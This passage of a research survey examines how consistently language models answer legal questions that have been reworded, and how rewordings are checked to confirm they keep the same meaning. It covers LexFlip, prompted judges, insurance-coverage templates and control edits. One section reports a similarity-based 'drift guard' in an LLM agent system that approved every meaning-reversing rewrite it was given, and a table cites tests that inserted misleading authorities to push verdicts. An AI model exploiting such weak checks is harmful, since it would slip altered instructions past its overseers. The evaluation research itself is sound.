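Swapping the insurer and the insured can reverse who owes a duty to whom, yet it had the smallest effect on the scores. More than half of the 373 edits swap "must" and "may", so the overall margins mostly reflect that one kind of change.

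### How instructions change a model's verdict

Baral's prompted judge was a DeepSeek chat model, which rated each pair five times on the ten-point scale that law students had used for FrJUDGE. Identical sentences averaged 10.00, unrelated ones 1.06 and edited ones 6.69. Under the law students' instructions, a score of 6.69 would fall near the border between "seems imprecise" and "accurate". The judge rated the edited clause no lower than an exact copy on 13.7% of the pairs.

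Baral attributes this leniency to the scoring scale, which deducts one point per error and so treats a reversed duty as a single mistake. The same model had a margin of 0.421 with instructions that closely followed the students' scale and 0.687 with a bare request that left out the list of error types. Repeating the same instructions changed the margin by only 0.002, so chance does not explain the difference. With the bare request, the judge did slightly better than the two-way entailment check.

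The judge also penalised changing "must" to "may" much more than changing "may" to "must", with average scores of 4.72 and 8.02 respectively. Baral concludes that the model was rating how serious a change was rather than whether the texts were equivalent. A consistency test needs a judgement of equivalence, because either change alters the question.

French grammar may account for part of that gap. French statutes often begin a prohibition with "Nul ne peut" ("No one may"), and replacing this with "Nul ne doit" ("No one must", in the sense of "must not") leaves the act forbidden. If LexFlip contains such edits, a high score for them would be correct. Nobody can check this from Baral's labels, because they are based on the type of edit and no lawyer has rated the individual pairs.

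### Predicting the experts' ratings

Baral also tested how well each measure predicted the law students' average ratings of the FrJUDGE simplifications. Each result is the average over ten random test samples of 89 texts.

| Measure | Correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.755 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 |
| Best embedding or BERTScore measure | 0.482 |
| Entailment, both directions | 0.395 |
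| Word overlap | 0.303 |

The number of words that a simplification gained or lost predicted the ratings better than any of the embedding, BERTScore or entailment measures. Its correlation with the ratings even exceeded 0.597, the average correlation between one student and the other four. Length works here because omissions were the most common error in FrJUDGE, and they usually shorten the text. But length is useless for detecting a reversal, since replacing "must" with "may" doesn't change the word count, and it had the lowest margin of all the measures on LexFlip.

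A measure can therefore agree well with experts on one set of texts and still miss reversals. The rank correlation between the two results across the 13 measures was 0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.75), and the interval is too wide to establish any relationship.

The choice of test pairs can also inflate a correlation. Beauchemin and colleagues trained their own measure, JUDGEBERT, on the students' ratings, and it reached a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of texts it was not trained on. When they added identical and unrelated pairs to the data, the correlation rose to 0.97. But the same addition raised BERTScore's correlation from 0.46 to 0.94, although BERTScore had not changed, because almost any measure scores such pairs correctly. JUDGEBERT passed both minimum tests only after training on such pairs, and Baral's comparison does not include JUDGEBERT.

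LexFlip is a preprint by a single author, and its strongest result, the margin of 0.670, needs the most caution. Entailment classifiers are trained on examples full of negation, quantifiers and opposites, which closely resemble Baral's edits. As Baral acknowledges, the margin may therefore reflect this training more than sensitivity to legal effect. The results for the prompted judge come from one model. The data set also contains no rewordings that keep the meaning, so a check that reacted to every change would have a high margin.

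### Why a threshold lets reversals through

LexFlip contains no sound rewordings, so it cannot show where to set a threshold. All seven embedding and BERTScore measures scored every edited sentence below an exact copy. A tester could catch every edit by accepting only perfect scores, but she would also reject every genuine rewording. To set a useful threshold, she needs to know whether faulty rewordings score lower than sound ones.

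*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes an automatic check that failed to catch changes in meaning. The check, called a drift guard, is part of a software system that uses language models to carry out tasks. It compares a rewritten instruction with the original and accepts any rewrite with a cosine similarity above 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the instruction's meaning, and it accepted them all. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608.

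The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so it had approved everything. Raising the threshold would not have helped much because the scores overlapped, with faulty rewrites between 0.832 and 0.9997 and faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. Frias measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty rewrites rejected and the share of faithful ones accepted. Guessing gives 0.5, and even the best threshold chosen with hindsight gave less than 0.6. Frias then applied five thresholds already in use elsewhere, from 0.30 to 0.95, to nine configurations of embedding models on two tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700.

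Frias attributes this to how people reword sentences. Reversing an instruction usually means changing only a word or two, while restating it faithfully in new language replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, reversals had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements. A score based on wording therefore tends to be higher for a reversal than for a faithful restatement. A tester who filters legal rewordings with such a score risks keeping the faulty ones and discarding the sound ones.

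Some embeddings carry information about whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Frias built a second set of examples in which reversals and faithful rewrites overlapped equally with the original. The two strongest models gave the faithful rewrite the higher score 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This advantage disappeared on ordinary rewrites, which had not been matched for overlap. When Frias put one of these models into the drift guard, the guard's decisions were no better than chance.

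The guard performed close to chance on negation. It did worse on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities, which both matter in law. In one set of examples, every weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

Frias's results for entailment are less encouraging than Baral's. An entailment model ranked faithful rewrites above faulty ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but 53% of the time (confidence interval 36% to 71%) on texts written separately. The two studies used different texts, and Frias's task was harder because the model had to accept faithful rewrites as well as react to faulty ones. An entailment model may therefore react to Baral's edits but still fail to separate sound legal rewordings from faulty ones.

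Frias's study is small too. The matched set has 80 pairs, all labelled by one annotator. The texts are short software and clinical instructions generated by a language model. The study shows how a threshold can fail, but gives no failure rate for statutes or contracts.

### Combining several checks

Some researchers combine checks so that one can catch what another misses. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, built such a pipeline for questions about facts and mathematics:

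1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question, following a cue such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone".
2. A program discards any rewording that shares more than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter text.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions are equivalent.
4. An entailment classifier has to give a score above 0.75 in both directions.

The second step uses word overlap to remove near-copies, but it would also discard an edit that swaps one word in any sentence with more than five distinct words. Most of the changes in LexFlip are of this kind. A rewording that changes most of the words and also drops an exception would get past this step, and neither LexFlip nor a similarity threshold shows how often the later steps would catch it.

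In the third step, the same model wrote and judged the rewordings, so it might have repeated its own mistakes. The group changed this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judge GPT-4.1-mini's rewordings. The group prompts each judge to decide whether a rewording expresses the same intent and meaning as the original, "without adding or removing constraints or changing sentiment". The judge must also consider whether the two could be used interchangeably, and whether they ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions and allow the same answer. It must reply with a single yes or no.

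A prompt that asks whether two questions have the same answer comes close to testing answer equivalence. But the prompt doesn't mention parties, exceptions, defined terms or jurisdiction, and a one-word reply includes no reasoning for a reviewer to check.

Five people checked the results by judging whether pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing". On 1,072 pairs from three question sets, their judgements matched the pipeline's decisions 96.9% to 98.0% of the time.

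| Question set | Pairs | Match with one model as judge | Match in the later pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 460 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 232 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 380 | 92.4% | 97.7% |

The two papers report the same number of pairs for each set and the same percentages for two of the sets, so they probably describe the same round of human judgements. On the mathematics problems, people disagreed with the single judge on about 29 pairs. After the researchers required two judges to agree, the number of disagreements fell to about 9.

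Stricter checking also lowered measured inconsistency, especially for the most consistent models, as the inflation formula predicts. Faghih and colleagues measured inconsistency as how often a model's result on the original mathematics problem differed from its majority result across all the wordings. With GPT-5 as a second judge, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 2.66% to 1.35%, while the rate for the less consistent LLaMA-3 8B fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. The second judge also reduced the average number of rewordings per problem from 8.44 to 7.30, which may explain some of the change.

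This is useful evidence for general questions. Faghih and colleagues found that two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B to a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. If 2% of the rewordings were faulty, about 4% of the pairs would contain a faulty one. Those pairs could account for at most 4 of the 10.6 extra percentage points, so most of the difference must then come from the wording itself.

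### Why the agreement rate does not transfer to law

The same percentages cannot be used as an error rate for legal rewordings. The researchers say the annotated pairs were ones the pipeline had kept. High agreement with human judgement on such pairs suggests that few faulty rewordings remained, but it doesn't show how many faulty ones the pipeline had caught or how many sound ones it had rejected. If 97% of the candidates were already sound, a program that accepted everything would match human judgement 97% of the time.

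The number of faults that remain depends heavily on how many there were at the start. Suppose a share v of candidates is faulty, and the pipeline rejects a share c of the faulty ones and a share f of the sound ones. The faulty share of those it keeps is

v(1 − c) / [v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

Suppose, using invented values, that the pipeline removes 50% of faulty rewordings (c) and 5% of sound ones (f). If 5% of the rewordings are faulty at the start, 2.7% of those that remain will be faulty. If 30% of legal rewordings are faulty at the start, 18.4% of those that remain will be. If a model changes its answer on 5% of sound pairs and 60% of faulty ones, the remaining faults would add about 1.5 percentage points to its measured inconsistency in the first case and about 10 in the second.

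The pipeline's error rates could also change on legal and policy questions. An insurance clause may contain a defined term, two conditions and an exception, so rewording it can lose more details than rewording a short question such as "What is the capital of France?" The 0.75 cut-off for entailment might reject many sound legal rewordings, given that a different classifier averaged only 0.78 on exact copies of Quebec statutes.

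Each pair received only one human judgement, a yes or no, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would agree. They state that their figure compares people with the pipeline, not with one another. The law students who rated FrJUDGE often disagreed, which suggests that a single reader's verdict would be less reliable for legal text.

To estimate c and f for law, a tester could have lawyers label a random sample of legal rewordings before the pipeline filters them, then compare the labels with the pipeline's decisions. For legal simplification, Baral advises using automatic checks to rank texts for human review and having a person decide whether to accept them. That advice also suits rewordings until someone has estimated c and f for law.

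## Legal studies that use generated or templated rewordings

Researchers who test language models on reworded legal questions have produced the rewordings in two main ways. Some have another language model reword the questions freely. Others write a few fixed question forms, or templates, by hand and fit every question into them. Free rewording can change any part of a question, while a template changes only the part its writer chose, so the two methods require different evidence that the meaning has stayed the same.

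### Twenty wordings for Duke Ellington's contract

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) propose that courts use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. One example is a 1961 royalty agreement between the musician Duke Ellington and his record company, EMI. The two sides split royalties equally after deducting the fees of third parties who handled foreign markets. EMI later gave this work to its own affiliates and deducted their fees too, and Ellington's grandson sued. The contract bound EMI and any "other affiliate". New York's highest court held that these words covered only affiliates that existed when the parties signed.

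Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the phrase was really so clear. A single prompt can lead a model towards an answer, so they gave GPT-4 the background to the case and a seed question, and had it write 20 variations. They put each variation to three models ten times, at a high temperature. The models most often read the phrase as including later affiliates. For a dispute about early repayment of a loan, Arbel and Hoffman instead repeated one question many times.

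They explain how GPT-4 wrote the variations, but don't describe checking that all 20 kept the same meaning. The question they quote is whether "other affiliates" would "naturally include only the existing affiliates" or would "potentially encompass" later ones. A reader could accept both, since a phrase may naturally suggest existing affiliates and still potentially cover new ones. A check would have been useful because a variation that left out "naturally" or "potentially" would require a firmer judgement and might deserve a different answer.

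In all 20 variations, "yes" also meant agreement with the court. A model biased toward answering "no" would seem to reject the court's reading whatever the contract said, and averaging over the 20 wordings would not remove that bias.

The 200 answers per model also give less information than 200 independent answers would. If answers to the same wording have a correlation of ρ, the 200 are equivalent to about 200/(1 + 9ρ) independent answers. This is 36 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if repeats of the same wording always get the same answer. Where wording affects the answers, adding wordings gives more information than adding repeats.

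Arbel and Hoffman hoped that using many phrasings would cancel out the slant of any one of them. They were not trying to measure inconsistency. They suggest that judges also use many phrasings when the parties argue over prompts. With this method, a faulty variation shifts the average, and the shift is largest if GPT-4 made the same mistake in several variations.

### Choi's 2,000 rewordings per scenario

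Jonathan Choi expanded this experiment in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, he took five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He then compared the probabilities that language models gave to the two possible answers. He found considerable sensitivity to phrasing across various models, training methods and ways of processing the models' output.

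Each paraphrase covered the scenario, the question and the term under interpretation. If Claude replaced that term with a near-synonym, the paraphrase may not keep the original meaning, just as "gardening" is a poor substitute for "landscaping". If Claude kept the term, it may still have changed a fact or a condition.

Purushothama and colleagues object that Choi's variations "at times involve more substantial changes in wording" than their own, but they do not count such cases or give an example. Larger changes in wording risk altering the legal meaning, but they do not prove that it was altered, because a rewording can replace most of the words and still keep that meaning.

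How much a few faults would matter depends on how the researcher summarises the results. Suppose a model gives the answer "covered" an average probability of 0.70 on sound rewordings, with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. About 95% of the sound rewordings then produce a probability between 0.60 and 0.80. Now suppose that a share v of 5% is faulty, and that these average 0.20 with the same standard deviation. If δ is the gap between the two averages, the overall standard deviation is

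√(σ² + v(1 − v)δ²) = √(0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.12

The middle 95% of results now runs from 0.20 to 0.80, more than double its previous width, because the faulty rewordings make up the bottom 5% and the 2.5% cut-off falls among them. The middle half barely widens, from 0.067 to 0.072. A researcher who reports only the extremes of such a distribution may therefore be reporting the effect of faulty rewordings.

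In this example all 100 faulty rewordings are at the bottom, so reading the most extreme rewordings finds them quickly. But the reader should not know which results the rewordings produced, or she may reject a sound one just because the model responded oddly to it.

### Two replies

Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts Choi's finding about language models but denies that it applies to all AI. He says ChatGPT gave "different answers every time" as Choi rephrased the questions. That cannot be literally true when a model chooses between two answers. A change in probability from 0.9 to 0.7 also indicates sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't change the answer.

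Kieffaber and his co-authors offer an alternative called Arbitrus, a classifier, which is a program that assigns each case to one of a set of categories. They ran what they call a "mini-Choi test" on it and report perfect consistency across all the variants. They also argue that consistency is a judge's highest purpose, as long as the law can still be amended, and that the Choi test is therefore the defining test of fitness to judge. Because they built the system they tested, someone with no stake in it needs to repeat the result.

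Even a perfect consistency score from an independent evaluation would be hard to interpret unless someone had checked that the rewordings kept the question's meaning. If a rewording changes the meaning, a system that gives the same answer anyway looks more consistent than one that correctly changes its answer.

James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein oppose the use of language models in judging more generally. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), a post on The Laboratorium announcing their article of the same name, Grimmelmann calls the experimental results "brittle and arbitrary". Purushothama and colleagues summarise the article's argument as two gaps. The reliability gap is that models do not always give consistent and reproducible answers. The epistemic gap is that a model's conclusion may not accurately measure how people ordinarily understand the words.

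Rewordings can test only whether a model answers consistently. That is enough for Kieffaber, who treats consistency as the main virtue in a judge. Someone who consults a model to learn what "landscaping" means to most people also needs the answer to be accurate.

### Nine forms of 138 questions

Purushothama and colleagues used templates to keep the content of the question as constant as they could. They applied nine question forms to 138 items about insurance claims, which an earlier team had built from 46 scenarios based on real policies. In one item, a car policy covers accessories while they are in the car, and a minor accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system. The model has to decide whether the system is an "accessory".

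Every question begins by asking how ordinary speakers of English would understand the disputed term, and the table shows how the rest varies. For each model and item, most of the nine forms led to the same answer, either "covered" or "not covered". The last column shows how often each form led to the other answer.

| Form | Rest of the question | Reply that means "covered" | Minority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
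| Yes/no | Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 188 |
| No/yes | Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 275 |
| Negation | Is John not covered? | No | 489 |
| Options flipped | A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 493 |
| Agreement | Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 501 |
| Options | A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 809 |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 918 |
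| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 1,045 |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 1,256 |

The researchers tested 15 models at a temperature of zero. They used the probabilities each model gave to the possible first words of its reply to classify its answer as "covered" or "not covered". To check this method, they read all 1,242 replies from one model and found that the method had misread only ten. Misread replies are therefore unlikely to explain much of that model's inconsistency.

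In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 items, the model answered "covered" to at least one form of the item and "not covered" to at least one other. The remaining nine were unanimous. Tossing a coin for each of the nine forms would have produced about eight unanimous results, because nine tosses all land the same way once in 256 attempts on average.

A measure that counts any change of answer is strict when there are nine wordings. The researchers' counts also give the number of pairs of wordings that produce different answers. If m of the nine wordings produce the majority answer, m(9 − m) of the 36 possible pairs differ. Averaged over all models and items, 47% of pairs differ, compared with 50% for coin tosses. GPT-4 did better, at 31%.

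### Models that repeat themselves

Much of this inconsistency may have little to do with phrasing. When the researchers asked the plain yes/no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 items, and three of those six gave it to all 138. In the earlier human survey, most respondents thought the claim was covered in 84 items and not covered in the other 54.

If a model replies "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always picks option A, its answers mean that John is covered under five of the forms in the table and not covered under the other four. A model that always says "no", or always picks B, also produces a five-to-four split. In each case 20 of the 36 pairs of forms disagree, so the measured inconsistency is 56%, even though the model's answers don't depend on the wording.

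The smallest Llama model with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) has about a billion parameters and fits this pattern closely. It answered "covered" to all 138 yes/no questions, and its answers split five to four on 129 of the items.

The forms are still sound, because they exposed a model that was ignoring the facts. Nine forms in which "yes" always meant "covered" would not have done so. But "sensitivity to phrasing" is the wrong name for the cause. A tester can distinguish it from a habit of saying yes by also reporting how often the model's raw reply changed. If the reply is always "yes" while the judgement flips, the model has a habit of saying yes.

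The choice of models also limits what the figure of 2,061 shows. To test the claim that training on enormous amounts of text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning, the researchers chose mainly base models, which have learned only to predict text, and instruction-tuned versions of them. The exception is a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the others have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the largest have 70 billion. None of the models is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

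These models are older than those of 2026. Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers have since tested GPT-5 on similar materials, with fewer question forms. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it used reasoning, though its answers still did not match people's well.

### Do the nine forms ask the same question?

The evidence that the nine forms are equivalent comes mostly from the design. The facts, the policy and the disputed term stay the same, and anyone can inspect the questions. This is much better evidence than a statement that a language model was told to preserve the meaning. But the researchers did not test the nine forms on people, and they concede that "disagree that John is not covered" is hard for people too.

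The human answers come from the earlier survey, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States gave about 30 judgements on each item. They answered a tenth question, about whether they thought the policy covered the claim. It did not mention ordinary speakers or single out a disputed term, and they could also reply "can't decide".

The difference between the questions may matter in one example that the researchers use to show GPT-4 departing from human judgement. A home insurance policy covers damage from a "sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. GPT-4 was told to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is clearly inside the house. People who looked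 at the whole clause could object that paint is not water. Both answers may be reasonable because the two questions direct attention to different words.

A less obvious problem with the agreement forms is that they can count an undecided reader's coherent answers as a contradiction. If a reader cannot decide whether John is covered, she may answer "no" both when asked whether she agrees that he is covered and when asked whether she agrees that he is not. The scoring converts these answers to "not covered" and "covered" and counts a contradiction. The same happens if she says she does not disagree with either statement. The forms are answer-equivalent for a reader who has decided, but may not be for one who hasn't, and all the items concern terms whose application is uncertain.

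The largest instruction-tuned Llama model overwhelmingly agreed that the person in the scenario was not covered. When the statement changed to "covered", the share of its answers that favoured cover moved by 46 percentage points, which must have been a rise because so few had favoured it before. The model therefore often agreed with both statements, as a respondent who tends to say yes would. Indecision does not explain this, because an undecided reader would have agreed with neither.

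The researchers also recalculated their results without the four most disruptive forms, the last four in the table. Even then, only 33% of the combinations were unanimous. Five coin tosses would all match about 6% of the time, so the models were no longer close to chance, but they were still far from consistent.

| | All nine forms | Without the four most disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, all 15 models | 0.4% | 33% |
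| Pairs that disagree, all 15 models | 47% | 31% |
| Unanimous, GPT-4 | 4% | 67% |
| Pairs that disagree, GPT-4 | 31% | 14% |

Removing four forms cuts GPT-4's measured inconsistency by more than half, to 14%. This is the better estimate for anyone who thinks the hard forms change the task, but it may be too low. The researchers removed forms because they caused disagreement, which lowers measured inconsistency whether or not the forms are faulty. One of them, "A. Covered. B. Not covered.", differs from a form they kept only in the order of the options, so neither is a faulty rewording of the other.

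It would be fairer to remove forms on which people's answers also change. A tester could show each of the nine forms to a different group and compare the share in each group that judges the claim covered. With 30 answers per item and form, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points for a single item and about 2 points over all 138 items. Testing all 138 would take 37,260 judgements, about nine times as many as in the earlier survey. Testing 20 items would take 5,400 judgements and give a margin of about 6 points.

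Fixed templates can also contain clerical errors. In the researchers' published example about the satellite navigation system, the policy and the car belong to Steve, but the question asks whether Ken is covered. The error is probably in the table, not the prompts. If it were in the prompts, the correct judgement for every form of the question would be "not covered" or that coverage can't be determined, and a model's consistency on that item would be weak evidence of how it understands "accessory".

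### Rewriting the facts in everyday language

Templates don't reword the facts of a case, but people who need legal help describe those facts in their own way. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* (2026) tests how much this matters, using scenarios from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks for language models. LegalBench questions use expert phrasing, so the researchers rewrote each scenario in calm lay language, then rewrote the calm version to sound distressed. They changed only the scenario text, not the instructions to the model or the scoring.

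Of three frontier models, one was almost completely robust to the rewording. The most affected model performed significantly worse on the calm version than on the expert version, and significantly worse again on the distressed version.

A steady fall of this kind may mean that the model handles lay language less well, or that mistakes build up in the rewording. The distressed version was written from the calm one, so it keeps any mistake in the calm version and can add its own. If each rewording damages 5% of the scenarios, almost 10% of the distressed versions will be faulty, and accuracy will fall from the original to the calm version and again to the distressed one.

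The robust model is some evidence against damage on that scale. LegalBench has an answer key, which most of the other items discussed here lack. Suppose a model answers a fraction a of yes-or-no questions correctly, and rewriting reverses the correct answer to a fraction v of them while the key stays the same. The model's measured accuracy then falls by v(2a − 1). For a model that is right 90% of the time, reversing 5% of the answers would lower measured accuracy by 4 points. If an accurate model's score barely falls, few rewrites can have reversed the answer. This reasoning would fail if the model had seen LegalBench in training and recalled the answers, or if it kept its answers because it missed the changes.

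The researchers found four patterns in the answers that flipped. In some cases, distressed phrasing improved the result by accident because the added emphasis clarified the problem. Suppose a tenant's question depends on whether her landlord gave enough notice. "The landlord gave notice two days before entry" might become "He only told me TWO DAYS before, I'm panicking". The facts are the same and a lawyer would accept the same answers, so the rewording is sound. But it emphasizes the deciding fact, which makes the question easier.

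Equivalent wordings can differ in difficulty, so a change in accuracy does not by itself show that a rewording is faulty. Emphasis makes a rewording faulty when it adds a legal conclusion, such as "He had no right to come in", or a fact, such as "he has done this before", that the original lacks.

Gains from emphasis can also hide inconsistency, so a consistency test should report how many answers changed. If eight of a model's answers change from right to wrong after the rewrite and five change from wrong to right, it has only three fewer correct answers, although 13 answers have changed.

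Making a reworded question more realistic can change its meaning, because a distressed person often leaves out the date, the written agreement or what she did first. A rewrite that keeps all of these details is a better test of phrasing but resembles a real enquiry less. If a rewrite omits the date, a different answer or a request for the date is not an inconsistency.

### Free generation or fixed templates?

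The amount of text that someone would have to read in order to check equivalence varies enormously between these designs.

| Work | What changes | Wordings | Texts to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel and Hoffman | The question | 20 for one contract | 20 |
| Choi | The scenario and the question | 2,000 for each of five scenarios | 10,000 |
| Purushothama and colleagues | The form of the question | Nine for each of 138 items | 9 |
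| *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* | The scenario | Two rewrites of each scenario | Every rewrite |

The law students who rated insurance clauses had up to five minutes for each one. At that rate, Choi's rewordings would take 833 hours to read and the nine templates would take 45 minutes. A reviewer could read a sample of the generated rewordings instead, but she would then know only roughly how many faults remain and would not know where most of them are. She can examine every template, discuss the difficult ones and publish them for others to criticise. The problem with undecided readers is visible only because the nine questions are available to read.

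A mistake in a template is repeated in every item. If one of nine templated forms is faulty, it affects eight of the 36 pairs of forms for each item, or 22% of all comparisons. Mistakes in generated rewordings are more scattered, unless the program keeps making the same mistake.

Templates also cover a narrow range of wording. The nine forms vary negation, agreement and the order of the options, but never the vocabulary or the way the facts are told. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts, which push the model to reply with a single word, probably differ from what a judge would type. A model could pass their test and still give a different answer when a lawyer describes the same accident in other words. Free generation or rewriting by hand can reveal this, but only if someone checks the facts in each version.

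A tester can get some of the advantages of both generated and templated rewordings when rewording the instruction. She can have a language model write 200 versions of the instruction alone, with the disputed term fixed, and ask two lawyers to strike out any that change the task. Applying 20 of the remaining versions to 138 items gives her 2,760 prompts with far more varied language than the nine templates, and the lawyers read only 200 short texts. Reworded facts need a separate, smaller test because the lawyers have to compare each version with its original.

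A judge may instead worry that a party will try one prompt after another until the model gives the answer the party wants, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". Such a party has no reason to keep the question's meaning, and a wording that changes it slightly may work best. A test of manipulation should therefore include rewordings that change the meaning. Their effect should be reported as manipulation, separately from the rate at which the model contradicts itself on rewordings that keep the meaning.

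## Control edits and formal encodings

A control edit is a rewording that deliberately changes a question's meaning, where the tester knows what the new answer should be. Such edits are a useful check on the model, whereas an unnoticed change in meaning spoils a consistency test. LexFlip uses control edits to test automatic measures of meaning, and they can test language models in the same way.

When the correct answer is "no", a model that ignores the statute and always replies "no" passes on every rewording that keeps the question's meaning, but it fails once the tester amends the statute so that the correct answer is "yes".

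For yes-or-no questions, let s be the share of sound rewordings on which a model keeps its answer, and c the share of answer-reversing control edits on which it changes its answer. Then s + c − 1 is 0 for a model that always says "no" (s = 100%, c = 0%) and for one that answers at random (50% for both). It is above 0 only if the model changes its answer more often on control edits than on sound rewordings, and it reaches 1 if the model changes its answer on every control edit and on no sound rewording.

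### One item, four versions

In an invented test item, a landlord returned a tenant's deposit 45 days after the tenancy ended, and the model has to decide whether he met the statutory deadline. The tester can change the statute's wording, its deadline, or both.

| | 30-day deadline | 60-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends. *Correct answer: no* | The landlord must return the deposit within 60 days after the tenancy ends. *Correct answer: yes* |
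| **New wording** | No later than 30 days after the end of the tenancy, the landlord must pay back the deposit. *Correct answer: no* | No later than 60 days after the end of the tenancy, the landlord must pay back the deposit. *Correct answer: yes* |

Different patterns of answers suggest different faults.

| Original | Reworded | Amended | Reworded and amended | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
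| No | No | Yes | Yes | The model follows the statute. |
| No | No | No | No | The model ignores the amendment. It may remember a 30-day rule or always say "no". |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The model reacts to the wording but not to the deadline. |
| No | No | Yes | No | The model applies the amendment only in the original wording. |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The model notices the amendment but gets every answer wrong, or the tester has scored the replies backwards. |

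An ordinary consistency test uses only the original and reworded versions, so it would detect a problem in just one of these rows. One set of four answers is still weak evidence, because random yes-or-no answers would match the correct pattern about one time in 16. The tester needs many items, including some where the amendment changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". Otherwise, a model that outputs "yes" whenever a large number appears would pass.

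The edit also has to change the outcome of the case. Changing a deadline from 30 days to 40 changes the law, but the outcome stays the same if the landlord missed both deadlines.

### Editing the facts or the rule

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that should alter a legal decision from changes that should not. They built 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases from templates for crimes such as bribery, drug offences and traffic accidents. Each pair records the edits, the statutes that apply before and after, and whether the two sets of statutes should differ. In one bribery case, they added an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to the police. The surrender triggers Article 67 of the Criminal Law, which can reduce the sentence.

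Combining several edits makes it harder to tell which one the model responded to. In a breakdown of part of the data, 42% of the pairs with a change of expression and 55% of those with irrelevant noise are labeled as pairs where the applicable statutes should change. Presumably these pairs also contain an edit that affects which statutes apply. Chen and colleagues don't mention having lawyers review the labels, so some may be wrong.

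The researchers tested GPT-5.2 with three kinds of prompt and as part of their own system, LexGuard, which translates statutes into logical conditions and checks them with a program.

| System | Named exactly the right statutes after an edit that should change them | Named the same statutes after the addition of misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning instructions | 71% | 4% |
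| GPT-5.2, with worked examples | 74% | 7% |
| LexGuard | 77% | 26% |

The very low figures in the last column come from tests that added invented legal authorities or orders to reach a particular verdict, so they do not measure sensitivity to rewording. These cases also came from other collections, in which four or five statutes typically apply, and adding or dropping a single statute counts as a change. The reported rates imply that GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt named exactly the right statutes in only about 2% of these cases before the misleading text was added. Without a repeat baseline, nobody can tell how much of the instability came from that text.

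Doyle and Tucker (2026), in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, kept the prompt and the facts fixed and changed the rule. US states often disagree on legal questions, so the tests required a model to apply the rule that most states follow, a rule that few follow, or a hypothetical rule that none follow. The tests covered damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 fact patterns in which the choice of rule would change the outcome.

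In their abstract, Doyle and Tucker report that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. They conclude that models may rely on similarity to their training data, and that a common rule may interfere with a rarer one that contradicts it. This would explain the poor results on minority rules, but hypothetical rules also contradict the majority rule, and models handled them better. The minority rules may also have been harder to apply. With about 30 fact patterns in total, a few difficult ones could affect this ranking.

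The result still matters for consistency tests, most of which use real law. A model that has memorized the majority rule can answer correctly without reading the statute in the prompt, and rewording that statute will not change its answer. Its consistency is then weak evidence of how it would handle a new or unusual rule.

### Why artificial rules are easier

Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, applied both kinds of edit to invented rules. A typical example begins with a fact such as "Anne is green or blue" and a chain of rules under which green things are cold, cold things are rough, and so on. They trained three small models on 80 examples with true-or-false questions, then tested them on altered versions. Some alterations used laws of logic that preserve meaning, such as contraposition, which turns "if Anne is green, she is cold"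 into "if Anne is not cold, she is not green".

| Change to the example | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant rule removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One equivalent rewrite (lowest of six types) | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Two to five equivalent rewrites combined | 100% | 65% | 99% |
| Essential rule removed | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Contradictory fact added | 0% | 0% | 0% |

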